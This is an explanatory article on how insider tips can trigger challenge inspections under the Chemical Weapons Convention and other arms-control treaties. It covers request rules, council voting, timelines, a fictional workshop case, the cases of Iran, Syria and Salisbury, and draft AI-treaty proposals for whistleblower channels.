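# Insider tips as triggers for challenge inspections under arms-control treaties

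## What is a challenge inspection, and how could an insider's report lead to one?

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by international inspectors to a place where one state suspects another of breaking an arms-control treaty. The place can be anywhere on the suspected state's territory, including sites that state has not declared (listed as relevant to the treaty). The main model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical arms and took effect in April 1997. Any member (the requesting state) may demand a challenge inspection of any other (the inspected state), though no member has ever done so.

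A demand for a challenge inspection needs a suspicion, which may come from satellite pictures, intercepted calls or sometimes a tip. In a tip, someone with inside knowledge reports a suspected violation to a government, the inspectors' organisation or the public. Tips can matter a great deal when a treaty's own checks are weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections, and according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the work.

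Most experience with inspections comes from two organisations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the chemical treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that the OPCW has about 100 enforcement staff and that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Each organisation is an inspectorate, an international body that employs inspectors, and has an executive council, a smaller group of member states that governs it between full conferences. The IAEA's council is called the Board of Governors.

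States can also inspect each other instead of relying on an inspectorate. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party agreements rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Mutual inspection becomes hard to coordinate when a treaty has many members, and the inspected state cannot so easily dismiss a neutral staff's findings as political.

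### Routine inspections and inspections on suspicion

Most inspections check a site against what the state has declared, and involve no suspicion. Britain, for example, submits detailed annual declarations on plants that work with certain chemicals. According to DESNZ, the government department in charge, most of Britain's declared industrial sites are eligible for an OPCW visit.

Nuclear inspections follow a similar pattern, within tight limits. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for the agency's agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. It limits routine inspectors to "strategic points" that the agency and the state agreed on beforehand. A facility with very little nuclear material gets at most one routine inspection a year. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive facilities and a week for the rest, but it may make some routine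 visits unannounced.

Visits like these can establish that a declared plant is operating as its owner said. They reveal little about undeclared plants, which is where a government has an obvious reason to put anything it wants to hide. The discovery of a clandestine nuclear weapons programme in Iraq made this weakness clear. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) recounts that the Board of Governors affirmed in February 1992 that the agency must verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, which means looking for what the state left out.

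The IAEA has the special inspection for that purpose, a power to seek information or access beyond routine inspections when what a state has provided is inadequate. It resembles a challenge inspection, but the agency starts it on its own judgement, so no rival state has to make an accusation. The agency must also consult the inspected state first and obtain the extra access by agreement with it, with a separate procedure for disputes. That agreement is not guaranteed. When the agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, Pyongyang refused the necessary access, according to the Washington Institute.

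Complementary access is stronger than a routine visit but milder than a special inspection. Inspectors can use it to resolve questions or inconsistencies in a state's declarations if the state has accepted an additional protocol, as many have. The Board approved the model text for these protocols in 1997. The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice, but as little as two hours when its inspectors are already at the site for other work.

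A treaty needs both routine inspections and inspections prompted by suspicion, because each covers a gap in the other. Routine inspections discourage cheating at declared sites, show inspectors what normal activity looks like, and let them visit a country without accusing it. But a country can still cheat at undeclared sites, and only inspections that can reach those sites make that risky. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls the challenge inspection a "safety net" beside the routine system and reports that the convention's framers expected the two together to be stronger than the sum of their parts.

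### Five stages from tip to entry

An insider's report can lead to a challenge inspection in five stages: the insider speaks, a state or inspectorate receives the tip, a state formally requests an inspection, the council decides, and inspectors enter the site. There is no real challenge inspection to illustrate these stages, so the best worked example is fictional. Tucker's book describes a workshop in Washington in May 2002, where 28 experts from eight countries talked through an invented case set in a fictional country called D.I.R.E.

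The insider in this case is a worker at the Chamberlain Facility, a state-owned chemical complex that D.I.R.E. has never declared. He does nothing more than tell an American paediatrician, who is in the country with a humanitarian organisation, that a plant at the complex is making "gas warfare agents". The doctor can describe him in detail but does not know his name.

Back in the United States, she reports the tip to the State Department. The tip is second-hand and nobody can question the source again, so its weight depends on corroboration, meaning independent evidence that supports it. American intelligence has intercepted a telephone call in which two plant managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a Ministry of Defence order, and one of the chemicals is an ingredient of nerve agents. Overhead infrared images show work at night, which is abnormal for the complex. Such intercepts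 and images are national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools. States have long relied on them to check treaties. In the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means.

On the advice of the National Security Council, the president then decides to formally request an inspection, and the American delegation hands a letter to the OPCW's Director-General. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the Chemical Weapons Convention annex that governs such visits, requires a request to identify the country and the type of site, the treaty provisions in question and the information behind the concern. The annex sets no explicit rule on how probable a violation must look, or what kind of evidence must exist, before an inspection may start.

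The inspectors' written orders describe the basis for the concern as including "a report by a U.S. citizen and photographs". They do not mention the worker at the plant or the intercepted call. This protects both sources, but it leaves the inspectors knowing less about the origin of the suspicion than the government that sent them.

The council's power over the inspection then depends on the voting rule. Under a red-light rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The chemical treaty uses this rule and requires a three-quarters majority of the council to halt a challenge inspection. Under a green-light rule, the inspection goes ahead only if the council votes to approve it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in its draft AI agreement and requires the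 council's consensus. The suspected state therefore needs to find votes under a red-light rule, while the state that believes the tip needs to find them under a green-light rule. In the fictional case, the council meets the same afternoon, the opponents lack the votes, and preparations continue.

Inspectors at the site are subject to managed access, a set of negotiated limits on what they may see, meant to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Under the chemical treaty, for example, the inspected state may cover equipment and log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation.

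D.I.R.E. makes full use of these limits. Its officials let the inspectors into only five of the research laboratory's fifteen rooms, all empty, and refuse a request to see what looks like a high-security area. They also refuse to provide samples from drums of apparent chemical waste and instead offer waste water from the treatment plant, in which the inspectors find no banned chemicals. They have told the entire workforce, including the one person known to have talked, to stay at home, supposedly so that the inspectors can move around more easily.

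The inspection ends with some ambiguities unresolved, and D.I.R.E. demands compensation for a "frivolous and abusive" request. The inspectors cannot tell whether they have missed a hidden weapons plant or taken part in a false alarm (an inspection or accusation aimed at a site where there was no violation). The case was invented to give the workshop difficulties to discuss, so it doesn't indicate how often inspections would fail. It does show that a tip can be good enough to get inspectors into a site but too vague to tell them where to look, since a building number from the worker would have helped them more than another satellite image.

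### The insider's place in existing treaties

The worker's small role in the story reflects the law. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the article of the Chemical Weapons Convention that creates the challenge inspection, gives only "each State Party" the right to request one. If an employee of a weapons plant sent the OPCW a letter with photographs and precise coordinates, it would not count as a request. In the nuclear system, the IAEA itself judges whether a state's information is adequate, so an insider who convinced its officials could have some influence, but the officials would still decide whether to act.

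A tip can therefore lead to an inspection only if a state or an inspectorate adopts it. The State Department could have filed the doctor's call and done nothing, and neither she nor the worker could have appealed. Even a true report can be dropped at this stage for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as a government's wish to stay on good terms with the suspected state.

The insider also has no guarantee of protection. Scher and colleagues say the IAEA's system encourages internal reports and provides channels for them. They add that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons) or in the agency's safeguards would protect an informant whose government retaliated. Protection would have to come from the informant's national law, which the retaliating government may well control.

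People have proposed a larger role for insiders since the late 1950s. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make it both a right and a civic duty to report violations to an international authority. Every member should write this into its own law, so that disclosure would no longer be treason. He drew on earlier plans by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who wanted rewards and asylum for informants, and by the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested a tax-free million-dollar award.

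Rotblat's evidence that people would come forward was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. At least half of those asked in each country said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and scientists and engineers were more willing than others, at 84% against 69%. Poll answers are weak evidence of what people would do with a career or a family at stake, and all six countries were democracies. Rotblat also saw that hoaxes could overwhelm such a system, and that a government planning to cheat could send them deliberately. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports and investigating the informant's good faith before acting. Neither the chemical treaty nor the IAEA's model agreement includes a duty of this kind.

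### Proposals for an AI treaty

No AI treaty with inspections exists, but researchers have published drafts. One, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs (the computations that produce a new AI model) above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities, and would ban some research, chiefly work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

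The paper calls for insiders to report violations because outside monitoring would miss some of them. It predicts that a determined intelligence service would notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but would find it much harder to detect a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers, or work inside a military facility. It also suggests that some participants in a secret project would themselves fear superintelligence and might speak up if doing so were safer, and that this possibility alone would deter governments from cheating.

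Their draft therefore includes confidential and optionally anonymous reporting channels, a ban on retaliation, and asylum for informants and their families. These provisions go well beyond existing treaties. Insiders still cannot start an inspection themselves, because that power remains with the council.

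## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention turn a suspicion into an inspection?

Once a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demands an inspection, other governments have little power to stop it, but the suspected state gets several days to prepare and a say in what the inspectors see. Both parts of this compromise date back to the negotiations in Geneva.

### From "open invitation" to managed access

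On 18 April 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, brought a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, where governments were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. According to the conference's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), he called undeclared sites the "most formidable challenge", because the weapons are easy to hide and a plant that makes them is hard to tell from an ordinary chemical plant. He proposed an "open invitation", under which each member would open all its military sites, and every site its government owned or controlled, to international inspection at short notice. Bush argued that the risk of detection would deter cheating, and he accepted that the United States would also have to give up some secrecy.

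People came to call the American demand "any time, anywhere" inspection, though Bush's wording left out private plants that no government controlled. The state owned nearly all Soviet industry, so the same wording would have opened far more of it to inspection than of American industry. The Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, told the conference that the draft was a setback, "especially on verification", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*.

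A minister told Parliament that the version negotiators then worked on came largely from a British proposal of 1986 (Hansard, *Disarmament Policy*). Britain also tested the idea in a two-year programme of six practice inspections at government-owned sites, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. Officials wanted to know whether they could show that a site was complying and still protect its legitimate secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office later shared the lessons with a Washington workshop, whose proceedings Tucker edited. He reported that no building is too sensitive for some form of access if the hosts prepare it carefully. He also warned hosts against being too helpful, because inspectors in the trials began to suspect that someone was steering them.

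In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, describes another British proposal that failed. In 1989 Britain suggested an "ad hoc inspection", which a member could have requested at any site in another country without alleging a breach. Developing countries found this too similar to the challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories, so it never entered the treaty. A member that wants inspectors at an undeclared site must therefore voice a suspicion or get the other state's consent.

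In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan jointly proposed a draft on challenge inspections, according to FAS's *CWC Timeline*. The United States also gave up its demand for "any time, anywhere" access. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty, counts this among the concessions that sped up the talks. The final text relies instead on managed access, which means the inspected state may not refuse an inspection but may negotiate access to each building. The term entered arms control with this treaty, according to Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert's *Managed Access*.

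### What a request must contain

A government can start quietly, by asking the OPCW's Director-General whether his staff could act on a request at once. The request itself goes to him and to the executive council at the same time. Under Part X, paragraph 4, of the Verification Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it must contain at least:

- the country to inspect, and the host country if the site is on foreign soil;
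- the point of entry, usually an airport, where the inspectors will arrive;
- the size and type of the site;
- the concern, including the treaty provisions at stake, the nature and circumstances of the possible breach, and "all appropriate information" behind it;
- the name of the observer whom the requesting state wants to send along.

The request does not have to give the exact location, which the requesting state may withhold until the Director-General has to pass it on, 12 hours before the inspectors land. The fictional American request in Tucker's workshop describes the site only as a commercial chemical complex of about 700 acres. The experts there recommended withholding the location because they assumed that the accused state would hear of the request from a council member or notice the preparations. They admitted that this has limited value, because a state that is breaking the treaty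 knows where it is doing so.

The Director-General must check that the request contains the required items, and must help the requesting state complete it if something is missing. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require him to decide whether the information is true, or even probable.

The treaty sets no standard of proof. It refers to "all appropriate information" and includes a duty to "refrain from unfounded inspection requests", but defines neither phrase. The workshop's experts concluded that a "concern" about compliance is enough. They thought a request should contain enough detail to justify an investigation but "can fall far short of an air-tight case" and need not reveal its sources. On that reading, one insider's report could satisfy the treaty if a government were willing to sign the request.

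The experts therefore treated the decision to request an inspection as political. Some wanted to lower the bar, both for evidence and for political risk, so that inspections would become ordinary. The group agreed that one or two inspections a year would be good for the treaty. But those who favoured a lower bar expected many members to oppose the change.

They also advised a requesting state to rely on open sources, such as press reports, and to brief its closest allies privately beforehand. Council members generally report what they hear to their governments, so secrets told to the council are likely to leak. This advice is awkward for a government whose best evidence comes from a frightened employee, because the evidence it can share most freely may be its weakest.

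Even if the request is vague, the inspectors still need precise information. The experts at the workshop suggested that the observer could provide it, since he travels with the inspectors, may make recommendations to them and can give the team leader details in confidence. They thought the final report should leave out any intelligence he supplies, because governments would otherwise stop supplying it. The most useful part of a tip could then reach the inspectors through the observer without passing through the council.

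The inspected state can block this channel by refusing the observer, and the only automatic consequence is that the final report records the refusal. The state can also accept the observer but keep him away from the inspection team. In one British exercise, the hosts confined a particularly inquisitive observer to a small room, and he called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

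### Asking for an explanation first

Article IX also gives a state with doubts the milder option of asking the other state directly for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also ask through the council, which must forward the question within 24 hours and should have an answer within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state may ask again, and the council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine the available information. The next step is a special session of the council, followed by one of all the members if the doubt has lasted 60 days or is urgent. France used this procedure in March 2026, when it submitted a joint request for clarification, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

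Member states disagree on whether they must seek clarification before requesting an inspection. Under the treaty, they "should, whenever possible" do so, but "without prejudice to" their right to request an inspection. Developing countries take this to mean that an inspection is a last resort, while developed countries regard clarification as optional. Asada, in Thakur and Haru, considers the developed countries' reading legally correct, and the workshop's experts read the text the same way. They added that, unless the evidence was overwhelming, many governments would take an inspection request made without private talks first as a "slap in the face".

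Questioning the suspected state first, however, alerts it and gives it time to remove evidence. The experts preferred talks between the two governments for minor doubts and going straight to an inspection for serious ones, such as suspected weapons production. A tip from inside a plant is an added reason to skip the questions, because a question specific enough to be useful may also expose the informant.

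### The council's twelve hours

Once the request arrives, the council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and only by a vote of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41.

The required majority is of "all its members", which makes an inspection harder to block. The requesting and inspected states may not take part in the decision, but if they sit on the council they still count towards the 41. If both are on it, 39 members can vote, and 31 of them, or almost 80%, would have to vote against the inspection to stop it. Nine members could prevent that by supporting the inspection, abstaining or staying away.

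In the fictional case, the United States, which requested the inspection, sits on the council and the inspected state does not, so ten other members could keep the inspection from being blocked by not voting against it. The scenario uses the council's actual membership in 2002, which included ten American military allies, so the inspection could have gone ahead even if all ten had missed the vote.

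The short deadline also makes an inspection harder to block. Tucker's experts pointed out that many council representatives were based in Brussels, not The Hague, and might struggle to arrive or get instructions from their governments in time. If the council fails to meet, the inspection goes ahead.

Asada concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. Because the council can only decide against an inspection, he thinks its debate would centre on whether the request is frivolous or abusive, and opponents would have to show that it is. The requesting state doesn't have to convince anyone that its tip is right. The treaty sets no limit on how many inspections a state may request or receive.

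Some legal limits on inspectors' access remain after the vote. If a member has a military base in a country outside the treaty, it must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in, but if the host country refuses, the member only has to show that it tried. A member must also allow the greatest access that its constitution permits, taking account of property rights and rules on searches. In Japan, a private owner who refuses entry faces a fine, which does not guarantee that the inspectors get in. American officials would need a warrant.

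### Five days from notice to access

The treaty's timetable runs mostly from the moment the inspectors reach the point of entry. These are the outer limits for an undeclared site:

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General sends the inspected state the request and the location |
| 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state has begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
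| 24 hours after arrival | The inspected state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The inspectors are at the perimeter and start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 hours after arrival | The inspectors have access inside the perimeter |
| The following 84 hours | The inspection takes place, and only the inspected state's consent can extend it |

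A state that uses every delay has about 120 hours, or five days, between notice and access. At most declared sites, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and go in after a briefing of no more than three hours. With the minimum notice before landing, that allows up to 39 hours between notice and access. The longest delay therefore applies to undeclared sites, which the challenge inspection was mainly meant to reach.

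Settling the perimeter, the line around the area to inspect, takes much of the time. The requesting state draws the first version, at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state may propose a different line, but it must include the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the inspected state's line becomes final.

A state can therefore enlarge the area but cannot shrink it. Tucker's experts saw that a state might want a larger area because it keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait, and gives the state more places to hide what it has removed from those buildings. Inspectors without specific information then have great difficulty finding it.

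How much the five days matter depends on the kind of evidence. Asada cites arms-control experts who believe that modern equipment would find traces of chemical agents in the vessels used to make them, even after extensive cleaning. He concludes that access to those vessels matters more than the five days. The argument is weaker for documents, or for sealed containers that someone can drive away.

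The timetable also depends on inspectors arriving promptly, and many members have not made the necessary arrangements. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry as of 31 May 2025, although a request has to name one. Another 20 had given no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 107 had provided nothing about the radio frequencies that a team could use. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly.

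### What can leave the site in the meantime

The treaty tries to stop a state from using the delay to empty the site, but the controls start late. Nobody has to record vehicles leaving the site until 12 hours after the inspectors land, which is at least 24 hours after the inspected state learns where they are going.

For up to 24 hours after that, the inspected state may do the recording itself, with traffic logs, photographs or video. Asada calls this "utterly meaningless" if the state wants to conceal its own violation. The workshop experts reported that the OPCW also did not consider the procedure credible. The inspected state may choose to let inspectors do the recording from the start.

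When the inspectors take over at the perimeter, they may log and photograph the traffic and inspect vehicles leaving the site, though under managed access the inspected state may limit what they see inside a vehicle. They may not search people who leave or the private cars they leave in, so an employee could drive out with incriminating papers. Nor may they search any person or vehicle entering the site.

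The inspectors must also avoid unreasonably delaying the site's normal work. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

In compensation, the inspectors can start collecting evidence as soon as they reach the perimeter. They may take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside. Asada considers this useful because chemical weapons are difficult to make without releasing telltale substances.

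### The fictional inspection, hour by hour

The invented case of the Chamberlain Facility in D.I.R.E. shows how far a state can stretch this timetable. The case begins with a worker's remark to a doctor. The American request reaches the Director-General at 7:45 a.m. on Monday, 1 July 2002, and the council meets at 1 p.m., well before its deadline that evening.

Transport is the first obstacle. The inspectorate wants to send 30 people, but it owns no aircraft, no charter plane is free, and the two airlines that fly to D.I.R.E. each have only ten seats per flight. At 4:00 on Tuesday morning, the Director-General notifies D.I.R.E. that an advance team of four will land that afternoon, and the team arrives at 5:00. The experts thought an advance team should have one person for each entrance to the site, plus one, which would mean five people for Chamberlain's four gates.

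As the treaty allows, D.I.R.E. then keeps the four at the airport until the other 26 and all the equipment have arrived and its officials have examined every item, which takes until 9:00 on Wednesday evening. D.I.R.E. also proposes a larger perimeter, and the OPCW tells the team to accept it with one small change. After a five-hour drive, the inspectors reach the site at 2:00 on Thursday morning, 33 hours after the first of them landed and three hours before the deadline. After the briefing, D.I.R.E. announces that they may enter at 5:00 on Sunday morning, exactly 108 hours after the landing. By then, almost six days will have passed since the United States submitted its request.

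The inspectors now have 84 hours for about 50 structures. They cannot make up for the lost time by taking more samples, because the OPCW estimated a team could collect and analyse only five to seven on site. OPCW policy also required software that hides part of each result to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest setting, the inspectors learn only whether a chemical on the treaty's most restricted list is present, not which one. The software does not report unlisted compounds, so finding a new kind of nerve agent would require an outside laboratory. The experts suggested dropping the software and analysing every sample in front of the hosts instead.

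Experts also criticised the search of the research laboratory, where D.I.R.E. let the team pick five of fifteen rooms by number. Random selection makes sense for a row of identical storage bunkers because any one can represent the rest, but each room in a laboratory may have a different use. Several experts thought the inspectors should have insisted on walking through the whole building with the doors open before choosing their five rooms.

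The team's other sources of information were also thin. The workforce was at home, so the team could interview only the manager of the complex. People are often more forthcoming in casual conversation than in a formal interview. Production logs, overtime sheets and purchase orders can reveal inconsistencies, but the OPCW did not recruit specialists in computer forensics, and the hosts may restrict access to computer records. That restriction would matter far more under an AI treaty. Inspectors may also not speak the local language. In a practice inspection in Brazil, none of them spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard.

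The experts did not consider the inspection's inconclusive end a failure. They thought a real violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building containing filled munitions, because refusal would do less political damage than discovery. Inspectors could realistically hope for a "whiff of cordite" at most. The experts advised the requesting state to explain from the start that it wanted to clarify a concern rather than catch a culprit, and that failing to find proof of a violation would not clear the suspected state.

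### The review for abuse

The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to headquarters and give the inspected state a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The council then considers whether a breach has occurred, whether the request was within the scope of the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right. Both states may take part in the review. Under the treaty, the council has only to "address" concerns about a breach. Asada explains that the United States had strongly opposed giving the council, or the conference of all members, the power to determine whether a violation had occurred.

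At this stage, D.I.R.E. demands that the United States compensate it for its expenses and lost profits and pay punitive damages for the bad publicity. The scenario ends before the council replies.

Article IX gives this demand little support. Abuse and breach are separate questions under the article, so a request can be mistaken without being abusive. A government that acted in good faith on a false tip would have a reasonable defence, unlike one that had invented its informant. According to Tucker's experts, a finding of abuse would need the support of two thirds of the council. Even then, the council need only "examine" whether the requesting state should bear any of the financial implications of the inspection, and the article does not mention punitive damages.

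The possible bill would therefore do little to deter a rich government. The experts worried more about the treaty's reputation, and warned that an unfounded request could damage it as much as never holding a challenge inspection.

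## Why has no state ever requested a challenge inspection?

States have been able to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, but none has done so. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, found no requests in the treaty's first quarter-century, and there appear to have been none since. In 2025 the OPCW was still reporting on its readiness to carry out such an inspection. In Syria, where the grounds for a request have been strongest, its inspectors have visited suspected sites since March 2025 under other powers. Those powers come from special decisions by the executive council, the conference of all members and the UN Security Council, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3 on Addressing the Threat* (2026) and *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian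 Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Governments have had plenty of suspicions, so they must have had reasons not to request an inspection. A request might expose an intelligence source, provoke a request in return, or find nothing and so help a guilty state. A powerful ally might shield the accused, or the evidence might disappear before the inspectors get in. A milder procedure might also seem good enough. These explanations can be tested against at least three cases in which a government had both an accusation and the right to request an inspection.

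### Three missed occasions

In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held "several thousand metric tons of weaponized and bulk agent". Both countries belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Washington never requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which Greengarden wrote as a law student at Georgetown University, recounts the episode.

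Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. Its president, Bashar al-Assad, declared 1,308 metric tons of chemical weapons, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, but chemical attacks continued. Researchers whom Greengarden cites documented at least 336 during the civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons.

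In the third case, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. They used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, another member of the treaty. It invited OPCW experts to Britain but did not request an inspection in Russia.

### What a request could cost

The fear of exposing a source best explains the Iranian case. Jonathan Tucker, who later ran the Washington workshop on challenge inspections, suggested that the United States may not have wanted to reveal the intelligence behind its claim. A request need not name its sources, but the location it eventually gives can point to an informant if few people know what happens there. Alternatively, American officials may have been surer that Iran had a programme than that any particular building belonged to it, and an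 inspection, unlike a public statement, would have tested their claim.

The need to protect secret intelligence is a much weaker explanation in Syria. Victims and witnesses had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks, and Greengarden argues that the United States could have based a request on these without using secret intelligence. The videos could have supported a concern, but they could not have shown inspectors where the weapons were, which is the harder part of a request and the part most likely to depend on secret intelligence. Once the coalition had bombed three sites, however, their locations were no longer secret. Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, asked why a government with such specific intelligence had not used it to request an inspection before the bombing.

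Under the treaty, an accused state can retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Russia could have answered a British request by asking to inspect Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory near Salisbury. Greengarden suggests that several states make a request jointly, so that no single state attracts the retaliation, and he expects the council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That expectation is too optimistic, because the voting rule makes a retaliatory request as hard to block as an honest one. A retaliatory Syrian request to inspect the United States, for example, would go ahead if ten council members besides the United States abstained or stayed away.

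Still, managed access would protect American secrets as well as Syrian ones, so a retaliatory inspection would be more of a nuisance than a danger. That nuisance seems unlikely to have deterred three governments that were willing to fire missiles at Syria while Russia was defending it.

The risk of a clean result was more serious, as one of the bombed sites shows. The Barzah research centre outside Damascus belonged to the agency that, according to the US Treasury, developed Syria's unconventional weapons. In November 2016 the OPCW's council ordered two inspections a year there, with "unfettered access" to every building and room. The OPCW notified Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would arrive ten days later. Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds two days before the team was due to travel. The inspectors did not get in until late February, more than five weeks after the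 first notice, and did not inspect all areas.

In March 2018 the OPCW reported that its two most recent inspections of Barzah had found no listed chemicals in the samples and no activity that conflicted with the treaty. The following month the coalition hit the centre with 76 missiles. Scientists who worked there told reporters that it made medicines, and they could cite the inspections as support. Even if inspectors had found chlorine there, it would have proved little, because drug makers use chlorine too and possessing it breaks the treaty only if the owner intends to use it as a weapon.

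Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that an OPCW visit that found nothing would give Russia "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". She was speaking of investigations of attacks, but challenge inspections carry the same problem. Greengarden replies that a failure to find evidence doesn't exonerate anyone and that a state can always ask again. That is legally correct, but a second request after a clean result would be much harder to defend politically against charges of harassment, especially if the requesting state could not explain in public why it still had doubts.

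### Whether an inspection would have worked

Russia has no veto on the OPCW's council, so it could not have used the council to keep inspectors out of Syria. Greengarden counts twelve council members that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the 2018 strikes. Eleven members could have stopped the others from blocking a request.

An ally can still revive the dispute over whether states must consult each other before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have held that they must. The European Union has replied that negotiators weakened the treaty's wording from "shall make every effort" to the present "should". The EU's argument is stronger, but an American request about Iran in 2000 would probably have begun with this dispute.

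Russia's protection of Syria mattered more after the finding of a violation than before an inspection. Security Council Resolution 2118 of September 2013 threatened Syria with measures such as sanctions if it broke its obligations, but when Western governments later proposed sanctions over chlorine attacks, Russia and China vetoed them. If an inspection had found a hidden store, the matter would therefore have gone back to a Council that could not act. In the Salisbury case, the accused state was Russia, which held a veto itself. A government has less reason to risk an inspection that finds nothing if it expects no consequences from one that finds a violation, so the ally explanation and the fear of a clean result reinforce each other.

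Greengarden acknowledges that Assad might also have ignored the law and refused entry, and thinks this would have permanently damaged the procedure. But a refusal would have been an open breach, which is easier to explain to the public than a gap in a declaration.

The importance of the treaty's five-day delay would have depended on what the inspectors were looking for. Several thousand tons of chemical agent in Iran could not have disappeared in that time. Syria's declared 1,308 tons took about nine months to leave the country, although the war and safety rules slowed the work. Traces can also last for years. In a Kurdish village in northern Iraq, a forensic team found sarin and mustard gas more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. Chlorine disperses quickly, but it reacts with wood, concrete and soil to form compounds that laboratories can detect later.

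Exit monitoring starts so late that small objects, such as a truckload of cylinders, could have left a site before it began, although Greengarden argues that it would have prevented Assad from moving weapons out undetected. Five days' notice would still have been much better than the five weeks' notice at Barzah. The delay hardly matters in the Salisbury case, because any well-equipped laboratory could have made the small amount of nerve agent an assassin needs, and Britain would have had to choose which one in Russia to inspect.

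### What governments used instead

Britain's choice of the milder procedure was reasonable. The victims and the traces of poison were on its own soil, so it did not need to enter Russia to prove that an attack had taken place. It requested a technical assistance visit, in which OPCW experts help a member state at its invitation. The experts took their own samples and confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but they did not say who had made or used it.

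Members soon filled part of this gap. A June 2018 decision lets the Director-General supply experts to help a state identify who was behind a chemical attack on its territory. In 2019, as Bertha recounts, members added Novichoks to the treaty's list of the most restricted chemicals, so states had to declare them from June 2020. Neither step gave anyone access to a Russian laboratory, and the visit to Britain could not have revealed the size or location of any undeclared programme Russia had in 2018.

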